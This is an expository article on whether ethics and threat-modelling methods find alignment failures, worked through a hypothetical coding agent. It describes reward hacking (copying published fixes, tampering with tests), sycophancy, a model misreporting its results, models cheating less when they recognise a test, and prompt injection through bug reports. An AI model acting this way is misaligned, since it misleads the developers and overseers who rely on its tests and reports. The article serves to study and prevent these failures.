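# Anticipatory ethics methods in machine learning engineering teams, and whether they catch alignment failures

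## What the methods are for and which failures count

An anticipatory method is a structured exercise, done before a system's release, to identify ways the system could cause harm. Teams that build machine learning products, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer, can choose from several such methods. Anticipatory technology ethics and value-sensitive design come from applied ethics and design research. Threat modelling and hazard analysis come from security and safety engineering. The pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed, comes from research on decision making. All of these methods rely on the participants' knowledge and imagination and do not require running the system, so a team can use them before the system exists.

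A careful reader of a product description can work out much of what may go wrong by considering who will use the product, with what data, and who might get worse service. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, worry instead about behaviour that training produces but nobody asked for. Whether anticipatory ethics exercises find failures of that sort, or mainly harms that follow from the product description, depends on what counts as a failure and as catching one.

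### From idea to release

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen steps that a machine learning product goes through, from defining the problem to retiring the system. The team first decides what problem the product should solve and whether an AI component would improve on current practice, a stage that *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) calls the value proposition. The team then collects, labels and cleans data. During pre-training, the next stage, a neural network learns general patterns from a very large dataset, which is mostly text if the product is a language model.

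OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining steps for ChatGPT in fair detail. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. As of May 2025, before a launch, the company ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, had experts try it by hand, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions fare in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on testing published with the model, describes testing that starts earlier. For the gravest risks, the company generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, then judges the release candidate together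 with the trend that led up to it. Some developers also let their own staff use a model before release, and OpenAI paused one such internal deployment after incidents with a long-running model.

A team can use an anticipatory method at any of these points, but it has different things to examine at each. At the idea stage it has only a description, and changes take little work. Before reinforcement learning it can examine the reward and ask what unintended behaviour would also score well. Just before launch it has a finished model, test results and a launch date. Published practice focuses more on the later stages. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic literature review, found that many studies deal with how organisations govern, release, monitor or correct models after development, and that data labelling and other early work get less explicit attention.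 Several alignment failures start in the middle, during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) has since proposed a checkpoint there. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

### An example: a coding agent before release

Suppose a team is about to release a coding agent, a language model that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files until it has a change to propose. Its customers will be software companies, and the agent will have access to their private code and a command line.

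The training follows published practice, described in detail in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) by the Qwen Team, which builds language models at the Chinese company Alibaba. An automated pipeline takes a bug report from a public project and the change that fixed the bug. It separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives the bug report and must repair the code. A script then runs the tests, and the agent earns a reward if they pass. The pipeline accepts a script only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the code with the original fix.

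The team wants a correct repair and uses passing tests as a proxy for it, but a wrong solution may pass and a correct one may fail. The flawed tasks that the Qwen Team describes include bug reports of a few words with no usable context, and tests that require a typographical error in the output because the original fix contained one.

### Application harms

Application harms are those a person can infer from what a product does, for whom and with what data. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 pieces of computing research and sorts the harms into five groups. Representational harms include demeaning or stereotyped portrayals. Allocative harms concern who gets loans, jobs and other goods. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. The other two groups are harms between individuals and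 harms to society.

If a bank screens loan applicants with a model trained on its past lending decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down one group unfairly, the model will probably do so too. An assistant sold worldwide may give poorer answers to speakers of less common languages. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude Opus 5's output varies by language. Without knowing how the coding agent learned to code, a team could quickly write down that it may serve programmers worse if they write bug reports in Portuguese, or that it may copy a customer's passwords into a log.

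### Alignment failures

An alignment failure is a case in which a system competently pursues something its developers did not intend, or hides that it is doing so. This definition excludes many ordinary faults that come from lack of skill, such as a coding agent writing broken code in a rare programming language. More training will usually help with those. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction, on the grounds that if a system plans towards the wrong goal, making it a better planner can make matters worse.

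A system can meet this definition without wanting anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only behaviour that fits some goal other than the intended one, and explicitly does not require a "desire" or an internal representation of a goal. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly uses "cheating" in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* for out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts, whether or not there was intent to deceive.

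*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple example, a video game agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and ignored it. The coding agent is another example. It finds the published fix for a bug, copies it, and passes the tests without working out a repair from the bug report.

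Copying the fix is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other forms, such as deleting the tests, writing code that works only for the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal of success. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own model, describes copying published fixes as a recurring failure in repair tasks. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of its agent's training runs and found that the agent had searched for solution files in 4.3% of them. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, against 60% overall. Tampering with the test machinery was more frequent, at 8.3%, but those runs passed only 41% of the time in an environment that the developers had already hardened. Training reinforces behaviour that passes the tests, so it would reinforce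 searching for solution files even though this was one of the rarer shortcuts.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, as the coin-collecting agent did. This can happen even when the reward is faultless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. A team that inspects the reward for loopholes could therefore find reward hacking in advance and still miss goal misgeneralisation.

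Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI reported that a sycophantic ChatGPT update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Deception here means output that gives people a false picture of what a system has done or will do. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when testers asked about it, though it notes that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a clearer case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reported solutions with numbers that differed materially from those in its code, which at first led the author to think the automatic grader had a bug.

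Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is an ability rather than a failure, but it can spoil the tests that would reveal failures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

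Whether this recognition changes behaviour is less settled. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting findings, including one of at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Part of the disagreement may come from what the model thinks the test measures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, up or down depending on whether the description was correct. The post by peralice fits that pattern. A line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a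 few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls them tentative.

### What "surface-level" means

People sometimes call application harms surface-level, meaning that they are easy to infer, regardless of how serious they are. A family can lose its home because of an unfair loan decision, whereas a coding agent that games the tests in a hobby project does almost no harm. An exercise that found only application harms could still be well worth the afternoon a team spends on it.

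Ease of inference also depends on the date and the participants. In 2026, an engineer who has read the developers' reports can list reward hacking without having to imagine it, while a product manager who has read only the launch plan probably cannot.

Some failures belong to both groups, and sycophancy is the clearest case. Anyone who hears that a chatbot gives personal advice and that its maker wants satisfied users can guess that it may flatter them. But sycophancy also arises in training, in ways that are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have tipped its model into sycophancy. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The entry "The chatbot may flatter users" describes only the application harm. A team will know where to look if it instead writes "Rewarding thumbs-up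 ratings will favour agreeable answers over correct ones", which describes a way training goes wrong.

### Four stages of catching a failure

An entry on a list protects nobody by itself. A team catches a failure only if it gets through four stages, which look like this for the coding agent:

1. Someone names the failure. A participant writes, "The agent may cheat on the tests."
2. The team describes it precisely enough to test. "If the project's history contains the later fix, the agent will copy it instead of working from the bug report."
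3. The team tests for it. Engineers plant a fix in the history of some practice projects, run the agent and read the record of its commands. The final code is not enough, since a copied repair can look the same as an honest one.
4. The team acts on the result before release. It cleans the histories, changes the reward, adds monitoring or postpones the launch.

A team can fail at any of these steps. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the 2025 update, but no release test tracked it. Naming a risk still matters a great deal, because a fixed test can only be designed for a risk that someone has named. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, with monitoring and adversarial auditing for the rest. Describing a risk after naming it is harder than it looks. The Qwen Team removed later commits from project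 histories and cut network access where tasks did not need it, but still warns that stronger agents may discover shortcuts that people would struggle to anticipate. Evaluation awareness can also undermine testing. Even if a team runs the right test, a model that recognises the test may behave differently in use.

Intervening at the last stage can work well. When the Qwen Team added a filter for badly designed tasks and a monitor of the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks the agent passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of a standard coding benchmark, and the share it solved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

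### Recall and precision

To compare exercises, researchers need to count hits and misses. A true positive is a real problem that the exercise reported. Recall is the share of the real problems that the exercise found:

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed problems)

Precision is the share of the reported problems that were real:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false alarms)

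Suppose the coding agent has 20 real problems, of which 14 are application harms and 6 are alignment failures. The team's exercise produces 12 entries, of which seven are real problems, all of them application harms. Overall recall is then 7/20, or 35%, and precision is 7/12, or about 58%. But recall is 50% for application harms and zero for alignment failures, so readers can't tell from overall recall alone whether an exercise catches alignment failures.

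Both measures also depend on knowing which problems are real. Researchers can use an expert's analysis as the standard, plant faults, or record what goes wrong after release. Expert lists and release records leave out problems that nobody has noticed, and the exercise probably missed those too, so measured recall will tend to be too high. Measured precision can be too low when a team acts on a warning. If the team reads "the agent may copy published fixes" and prevents the problem by cleaning the project histories, the warning will look like a false alarm in later incident records.

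A team can always raise recall by writing a longer list, but this usually lowers precision. Whether the longer list is worthwhile depends on how long each entry takes to check. For the coding agent, that might be ten minutes of reading command logs or several weeks of building a new test environment.

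## How anticipatory technology ethics and value-sensitive design work

Anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) and value-sensitive design (VSD) both produce a list of possible harms by checking a technology against human values such as privacy, fairness and autonomy. Without such a list, no one can count which harms a team foresaw and which it missed. ATE is mostly desk work for ethicists, who consult engineers and forecasters about a technology that may not exist yet. VSD takes place within a design project, where designers talk to the people the product will affect and change the product in response.

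A team can use anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) and value-sensitive design (VSD) together. The philosopher Philip Brey devised ATE for whole fields of technology, but *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) suggests that a team planning a specific product can run a smaller ATE analysis of it and use the result as input for VSD.

### Why ATE relies on forecasts

Early in a technology's development, people can still change it easily but do not know which products it will lead to. By the time it is widely used and its harms are known, it is much harder to change. One way for ethicists to work early is to consider only the features that every product will share. For example, engineers knew that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste whatever reactor they built. Brey calls this the generic approach and considers it reliable but limited, since few issues are that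 general. The alternative is to forecast particular products and uses and look for ethical issues in those. Forecasting identifies many more issues, but some will concern products that never appear. Anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) includes both approaches but relies more on forecasting.

Brey developed anticipatory technology ethics after reviewing three earlier methods. In ethical technology assessment, analysts stay in close contact with developers and compare a technology's projected features with a checklist of nine issues, such as privacy and sustainability. Researchers who use the ETICA approach collect ethical issues from government, scientific and company texts, rank them and write recommendations for policy makers. In the techno-ethical scenarios approach, analysts write stories about how a technology and people's moral views may change each other, and how the resulting controversies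 may end.

One of Brey's criticisms of the scenarios approach is that an analyst who predicts public controversies can miss important issues that the public never argues about because the technology is too complex or opaque. This is relevant to alignment because the reward used to train a coding agent is a good candidate for such an issue.

### Three levels, nine questions

An ATE analyst works at three levels. The technology level covers a family of techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. The artifact level covers the things people make with those techniques, such as reactors and smoke detectors. The application level covers the use of an artifact by particular people in a particular setting. For the coding agent, the technology is language models trained by reinforcement learning, the artifact is the agent, and one application is a hospital's software department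 using it to maintain the appointment system.

Brey's 2012 companion paper, *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, sets out what to ask at each level. At the technology level, the analyst asks whether anything about the technology is controversial in itself, as altering DNA is in genetic engineering. The analyst also asks which consequences will follow from nearly every product, as waste follows from nuclear power, and then what specific risks the technology's development carries. Brey's example of such a risk is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves and nobody can stop them.

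The same three questions apply to artifacts. A video game may contain degrading images, which are objectionable however people play it. Petrol cars emit greenhouse gases in almost any use. Smartphones carry a risk that companies will track their owners.

At the application level, the analyst asks whether a technology is used for an acceptable purpose, what unintended consequences this use has for users, and how it affects non-users, such as people who live near a factory that releases toxic fumes.

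The grey goo example concerns a technology running out of control rather than unfair service or lost privacy, so ATE has room for alignment failures. Its central concepts still lead the analyst to look for other problems. Brey defines an artifact as something that produces a desired result when people operate it properly in the right environment, and most of the nine questions concern what else happens while it does so. A coding agent that copies a published fix is a different case because the programmer operates it properly and the result looks like the desired one, but the fault lies in how the agent got there.

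### Where the forecasts come from

Brey recommends different sources for different levels of analysis. At the technology level, the analyst should ask engineers, who can describe the techniques and where they are heading. The analyst most likely needs nobody else at this level. For artifacts and applications, the analyst starts with existing forecasts and then consults a wider group that includes historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Science fiction is also an acceptable source of ideas if someone then checks that they are feasible. The analyst then varies the users, settings and patterns of use to see which new issues appear.

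Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, lists more formal techniques. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's forecasts and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Horizon scanning is a broad review of sources for signs of coming change. In backcasting, analysts start from a future they want and work out what would have to happen to reach it. Brey concedes that nobody had yet thoroughly tested how reliable these methods were.

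Under this division of labour, only the engineers describe the technology, so the analysis covers how training can go wrong only if they bring it up. An engineer could accurately describe the coding agent as "a language model that can use a command line" without telling the ethicist anything about the reward.

### Identification and evaluation

In the identification stage, the analyst compares each forecast with a list of values. The analyst first has to state what respecting each value means in practice, which Brey calls operationalisation. For example, information privacy is defined as people's ability to control who gets access to information about them. The analyst can then check whether a planned system is likely to give them that control.

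Brey's checklist groups its entries under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. The entries range from bodily harm to intellectual property and trust. None covers a system that pursues something its developers did not intend, although "responsibility and accountability" comes fairly close. Brey acknowledges that any checklist is incomplete and tells analysts to also read the ethics literature on the technology and to draw on their own intuitions or the moral views of stakeholders.

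Brey's worked example is ambient intelligence, meaning rooms and devices that sense people and respond to them. An earlier privacy analysis had identified four features of the technology, including invisibility. If people do not notice a device, they cannot know when it is collecting data about them. At the artifact level, a device that recognises emotions raises privacy issues because it has that ability. At the application level, a device may ask its user for consent, but a young child cannot give informed consent. Every step in this example requires only a description of the device, so the example yields only application harms.

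At the evaluation stage, the analyst judges how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant and which values conflict. In three optional later stages, the analyst can feed the results back into the design, assign responsibilities to designers, sellers and users, or advise policy makers.

Measured against the four stages of catching a failure, ATE is strong on naming problems, operationalisation can make a description precise enough to test, and design feedback provides a way to act. ATE has no stage for running the system to check whether the problem is real. This is reasonable for a method meant for technologies that may not exist yet, but a team about to release a finished agent would have to add that stage.

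### The revision: ATE Plus

TechEthos, a research project funded by the European Union, used ATE to study climate engineering, brain technologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The project ran into difficulties, and in *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a revision that later work calls ATE Plus. They criticized ATE for making too little use of foresight methods, relying mainly on experts, giving no clear account of time horizons and concentrating on negative effects. They also found the boundaries between its levels too vague for comparing very different technologies.

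ATE Plus therefore has finer levels, from a family of technologies down to a single use case. Analysts record both desirable and undesirable effects, and they consider plausible futures, whereas Brey asked about likely ones. Umbrello and colleagues object that judging likelihood always raises the question of who is judging and on what evidence.

They also lay out six steps. The analyst describes the technology and its uses, examines the underlying philosophical questions, and identifies values. Next, the analyst looks for familiar stories that shape how people judge the technology, such as "The rich get richer, the poor get poorer". The analyst then studies important stakeholders in their own surroundings and finally writes questions for designers to answer.

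Some of this could help a team find alignment failures. If a scenario only has to be plausible, participants can discuss an odd failure without first agreeing that it is probable. "Be careful what you wish for", a story Umbrello and colleagues mention, is a fair summary of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward, for example by passing tests, without doing what its developers intended. But someone in the room has to connect the story to the reward, and most of the added participants have never seen a training run. None of the four gaps concerned how a system learns.

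It is also unclear how well any version of ATE works in companies. *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) combines ATE Plus with two other approaches and sensibly adds a step for checking whether developers changed anything as a result. The paper says its framework has not been tested or adopted in industry.

### How value-sensitive design works

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed VSD since the mid-1990s. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value broadly, as something important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Designers explore values through three kinds of investigation, which they repeat and combine as the project goes on:

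- In a conceptual investigation, they work out what a value means and who has a stake in it. For the coding agent, they might ask whether "trust" means that programmers feel confident in the agent or that it deserves their confidence.
- In an empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting, with interviews, surveys, observation or experiments.
- In a technical investigation, they examine the technology, either to see how an existing design affects people's values or to design something that supports those values better.

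Designers must also identify direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. *Three Modes of Investigation*, a teaching page on VSD, gives the example of a pedestrian near a self-driving car that malfunctions. Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. The survey describes a project on a mobile app for bus passengers in which the analysis showed how important the drivers were.

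Values often conflict, between groups or within one person. VSD researchers call these conflicts value tensions and have devised tools for handling them. One is "value dams and flows", which Friedman and colleagues describe as a way to narrow down design options. Designers first remove any option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object, then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders like. Other tools help designers think more widely, such as the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards with design activities that prompt a team to think about stakeholders, time, values and what happens when a technology becomes widespread.

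VSD comes closer to testing than ATE does, because designers build mock-ups and prototypes and try them with people. These trials mainly show how people respond to a design and how it affects their values. They can reveal that reviewers trust the coding agent too much, but they are less suited to finding out whether the agent is trustworthy.

### From values to requirements

An engineer cannot build "privacy" directly. Designers often use a values hierarchy, a diagram that links each value to norms, which state what respecting the value involves, and each norm to design requirements. For the coding agent, one branch could run as follows:

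1. Value: privacy.
2. Norm: the agent must not expose customers' secrets.
3. Requirement: a filter removes passwords and access keys before the agent writes to a log.

If someone proposes dropping the filter because it slows the agent down, the team can also follow the links in reverse, from the requirement to the value it protects.

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard with a similar structure. An organisation that follows it describes how the system will operate and in what context, then elicits and ranks the values at stake. It turns those values into ethical requirements and uses a risk-based process to build them into the design. The standard leaves the choice of values to the organisation. It could give VSD-style work a firmer place in a company's procedures, but the quality of the requirements is limited by the concerns people raise at the start.

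### Adapting VSD to systems that learn

VSD was developed for systems whose designers largely decided what the system would do. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that machine learning changes this, because a learning system will probably acquire features that its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

An imaginary tax department illustrates the problem. It trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. The designers want the system to be free from bias, so they exclude ethnicity from its inputs, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a biased rule from unrepresentative data or from civil servants' past decisions. Even if the designers deal with those sources, it may behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and that inspectors cannot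 easily see.

Biased selection is an application harm, but the particular selection rule arises in training, much as sycophancy does. Writing a value into a learned system's specification is therefore not enough.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to value-sensitive design (VSD). Designers should use principles written specifically for AI as the norms in the values hierarchy. They should separate the values a system must respect from the social goods it should promote. They should also continue VSD after release, watching for unintended effects and redesigning the system when they find them.

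Two of the AI principles that Umbrello and van de Poel adopt are useful for alignment. One calls for requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and for release in small steps from the laboratory to the outside world. The other calls for safeguards against people who learn which inputs produce the output they want and then game the system. This second principle is about human manipulators, but a team could extend it to reward hacking by asking whether the agent itself could game the measure used to train it.

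Their most important change is to monitor the system over its whole life, which implies that designers will not foresee everything. That seems right, but it leaves much of the work of catching learned failures until after release, when they may already have reached customers.

### Who decides which values count?

Critics of VSD object that it gives designers many ways to collect values but no way to decide which should count. Interviews can reveal that managers want a complete record of what the coding agent did and that programmers dislike surveillance, but they cannot settle whose preference should prevail. Value dams and flows do give an answer, but they base it on how many people object and how strongly. If the agent's command log also records programmers' requests, a few strong objections could lead the team to remove the log, its best evidence of whether the agent cheats.

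Friedman and colleagues once proposed a list of thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, trust, accountability and calmness. Others replied that designers should ask stakeholders instead. Umbrello and van de Poel see weaknesses in both approaches. A fixed list can omit a value that matters in a particular case. Stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words or may hold values with no ethical weight, and designers may fail to invite the right people.

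VSD's defenders, such as Friedman and colleagues, answer that designers should justify which groups they include and leave out, and should keep their own values apart from those the project has agreed to support. The designers of one simulation of land use and transport leaned towards environmental protection, but the project was committed to representing different values even-handedly, so the team scheduled regular design reviews to keep to that commitment. The survey's motto is "progress, not perfection", and it notes that nobody demands perfect reliability or efficiency either. Umbrello and van de Poel go further and take some of the missing standards from a European Union expert group. They treat its principles, such as fairness and the prevention of harm, as limits that every design must respect, whatever the stakeholders say.

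This reply only partly succeeds, because someone still has to choose the outside principles, though if they choose openly, others can at least criticize the choice. But the objection matters less for alignment failures than it first appears. Managers, programmers and developers all want the coding agent to repair bugs honestly, but they don't know whether training has produced an agent that does. Sycophancy is more of a true value conflict, because users may enjoy flattery that harms them. A VSD team that interviewed users about a chatbot would have a good chance of finding it.

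### What each method yields for the coding agent

Suppose that the team applies both methods shortly before release, and that at least one participant knows how the agent was trained. The entries below are illustrative, so the proportions are not a measurement of recall. Their purpose is to trace each entry to the question behind it. The nine ATE questions could produce this list:

| ATE level and question | Entry | Kind |
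|---|---|---|
| Technology: is anything controversial in itself? | The model learned from code whose authors never agreed to this use. | Application harm |
| Technology: what follows from nearly every product? | Long tasks on large models use a lot of electricity. | Application harm |
| Technology: what specific risks does it carry? | A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without repairing the code. | Alignment failure |
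| Artifact: is anything controversial in itself? | The agent can read everything in a customer's private project. | Application harm |
| Artifact: what follows from nearly every use? | Programmers get less practice at finding bugs. | Application harm |
| Artifact: what specific risks does it carry? | Criminals use the agent to write malicious software. | Application harm |
| Application: is the purpose acceptable? | A company uses the agent's records to decide whom to dismiss. | Application harm |
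| Application: what happens to users? | Programmers who write bug reports in Portuguese get worse repairs. | Application harm |
| Application: what happens to everyone else? | A faulty change to a hospital's system cancels patients' appointments. | Application harm |

The only alignment failure comes from the question about specific risks at the technology level, and whether that question uncovers it depends entirely on who answers. A participant who knows only the launch plan might write "The technology could put many programmers out of work", which is a good answer but describes an application harm rather than an alignment failure. Brey's advice to read the literature gives the team another chance to find the failure, if they read developers' technical reports as well as works on ethics.

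VSD produces a different list, because it starts with people:

| VSD investigation and question | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: who uses the agent? | Reviewers approve long changes that they have not understood. | Application harm |
| Conceptual: whom else does it affect? | Volunteers who maintain public projects receive floods of automated changes. | Application harm |
| Conceptual: whom else does it affect? | Names and addresses from a customer's test data end up in the agent's logs. | Application harm |
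| Empirical: what matters to these people? | Junior programmers lose the small repairs from which they used to learn. | Application harm |
| Empirical: where do their values conflict? | Managers want complete records, and programmers feel watched. | Application harm |
| Values hierarchy: what does trust require? | The agent reports a bug as repaired when it has only made the tests pass. | Alignment failure, unless it is an honest mistake |
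| Technical: how does the existing design affect trust? | The reward is the same for a copied fix and an original repair. | Alignment failure (a cause of reward hacking) |

The entry about false reports is the more encouraging of the two alignment entries, because a team could reach it without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Programmers need to rely on what the agent tells them, so the norm is that its reports must be true. The team can turn this norm into a requirement that each report list every test the agent changed and every published solution it opened. Engineers can then compare reports with command logs on practice tasks. The team can thus use VSD to get from a value to a test, although the test could still mislead them if the agent recognizes that it is being evaluated.

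Designers are less likely to include the entry about the reward. If they take "the existing design" to mean the agent's screens and settings, they will never look at the reward. They have to count the training process as part of the technology, which VSD allows but does not remind them to do.

Neither list includes goal misgeneralisation. Every practice task in the agent's training contained a real bug, so the agent earned its reward only after changing some code. It may have learned to repair what is broken, or to keep changing code until a complaint goes away. If a customer reported a bug that did not exist, only an agent with the second goal would change code that was already correct. To think of this before release, someone has to ask which other goals would have earned the same reward in training, and neither ATE nor VSD includes that question.

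## How pre-mortems, threat modelling and hazard analysis work

Anticipatory technology ethics and value-sensitive design start from human values, while the methods in this section start from an engineering document. A pre-mortem starts from the project plan, STRIDE threat modelling from a diagram of how data moves through the system, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from a list of the system's parts, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from a chart of who gives commands to whom. Participants mostly think about what the document shows, so the choice of document affects which failures they find.

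### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for project teams of any kind. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts it with an ordinary critique, in which team members ask what might go wrong. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the plan has already failed and the team explains what did go wrong. NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a short guide from the US National Weather Service that summarises an earlier book by Klein, sets out the steps:

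1. Know the plan. Everyone must be familiar with it before the meeting, which takes about an hour.
2. Imagine a fiasco. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees that the plan has ended in complete, embarrassing failure. The ball does not show why.
3. Write reasons alone. Each person spends three minutes writing down every reason they can think of.
4. Pool the reasons. Each person reads out one reason and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. The group keeps going round until nobody has anything left to add.
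5. Revise the plan. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.

The team then takes the list out again every three or four months to check for early signs of trouble.

Klein claims two main benefits. One is that people think of more reasons why a plan could fail. When people ask what might go wrong with their plan, they usually still assume that it will work, which narrows their search. Imagining that the plan has already failed removes this assumption, and Klein cites a 1989 experiment as evidence that it helps.

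The other benefit is that people feel safe to disagree. Someone who doubts a plan may keep quiet in a planning meeting to avoid seeming disloyal, but in a pre-mortem everyone has to find faults. Klein describes a session about software for military planners. One man, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already created a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

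In that story, people in the room already knew both the problem and the solution. A pre-mortem could help with the coding agent in the same way. An engineer may have noticed that the agent sometimes searches for published fixes during training but kept quiet to avoid delaying the launch, and the exercise gives that engineer a good opportunity to speak up. Three minutes of writing probably won't reveal the problem if nobody present has looked at the training runs.

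The leader's announcement also affects which failures people think of. If the leader says that the launch was a disaster, people will picture angry customers, and they may write that the agent was slow, cost too much or deleted a database. But an agent that games its tests could look like a success for months. To get the team to consider this, the leader could announce that the launch went well and that a customer discovered a year later that many of the repairs had never worked. This departs only slightly from Klein's script, since the team still treats the failure as certain.

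### Threat modelling with STRIDE

Threat modelling is a systematic search for ways someone could attack or misuse a system. STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes four steps: diagram the system, match its elements to kinds of threat, work out specific threats and document them.

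The drawing is a data flow diagram with four types of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that interact with the product. Processes are the running software, data stores hold information, and data flows are arrows showing information moving between the other elements. The team also writes down its security assumptions, such as whether an attacker could listen in on the network.

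A simple diagram of the coding agent might have two external entities (the programmer and the public internet), two processes (the agent and the program that runs the tests) and two data stores (the customer's project and the command log). Eight data flows might connect them, including the bug report going to the agent and the test results coming back.

STRIDE has fixed rules for matching elements to threats. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six threats. The small diagram above therefore gives 46 combinations to check. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The same rules would give 166 combinations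 for that system. To keep the work manageable, the team analysed only the parts that used generative AI.

For the coding agent, the six categories could produce these entries:

| Category | What happens | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes as another. | An outsider sends a bug report in a senior programmer's name. |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission. | An attacker plants a harmful line in a public code library, and the agent copies it into the project. |
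| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something. | A programmer denies telling the agent to delete a database, and the log does not show who did. |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information. | Instructions hidden in a bug report make the agent publish private code. |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system. | An attacker sends thousands of bug reports, and customers have to wait. |
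| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that they should not have. | A junior programmer gets the agent, which has wider access, to change the payment system. |

All six are application harms. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real incident on the code-sharing site GitHub that is similar to the information disclosure entry.

The team uses threat trees to get from a category to a specific threat. A threat tree is a branching checklist that starts with a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and divides it into more specific ways it could happen. The team discards any branch that its assumptions rule out. For example, if only trusted employees can file bug reports, the team can discard the branch in which a stranger hides instructions in one.

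Assumptions can therefore exclude alignment failures from the analysis before anyone has discussed them. A team might reasonably list "The agent follows its instructions" as an assumption, since most software does what its code specifies. The team would then discard every branch in which the agent itself does the tampering.

Some researchers have revised STRIDE for AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) counts contaminated training data as tampering. It counts jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) as elevation of privilege. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. These changes cover newer attacks, but some failures involve no attacker, such as when a coding agent alters a test to pass it.

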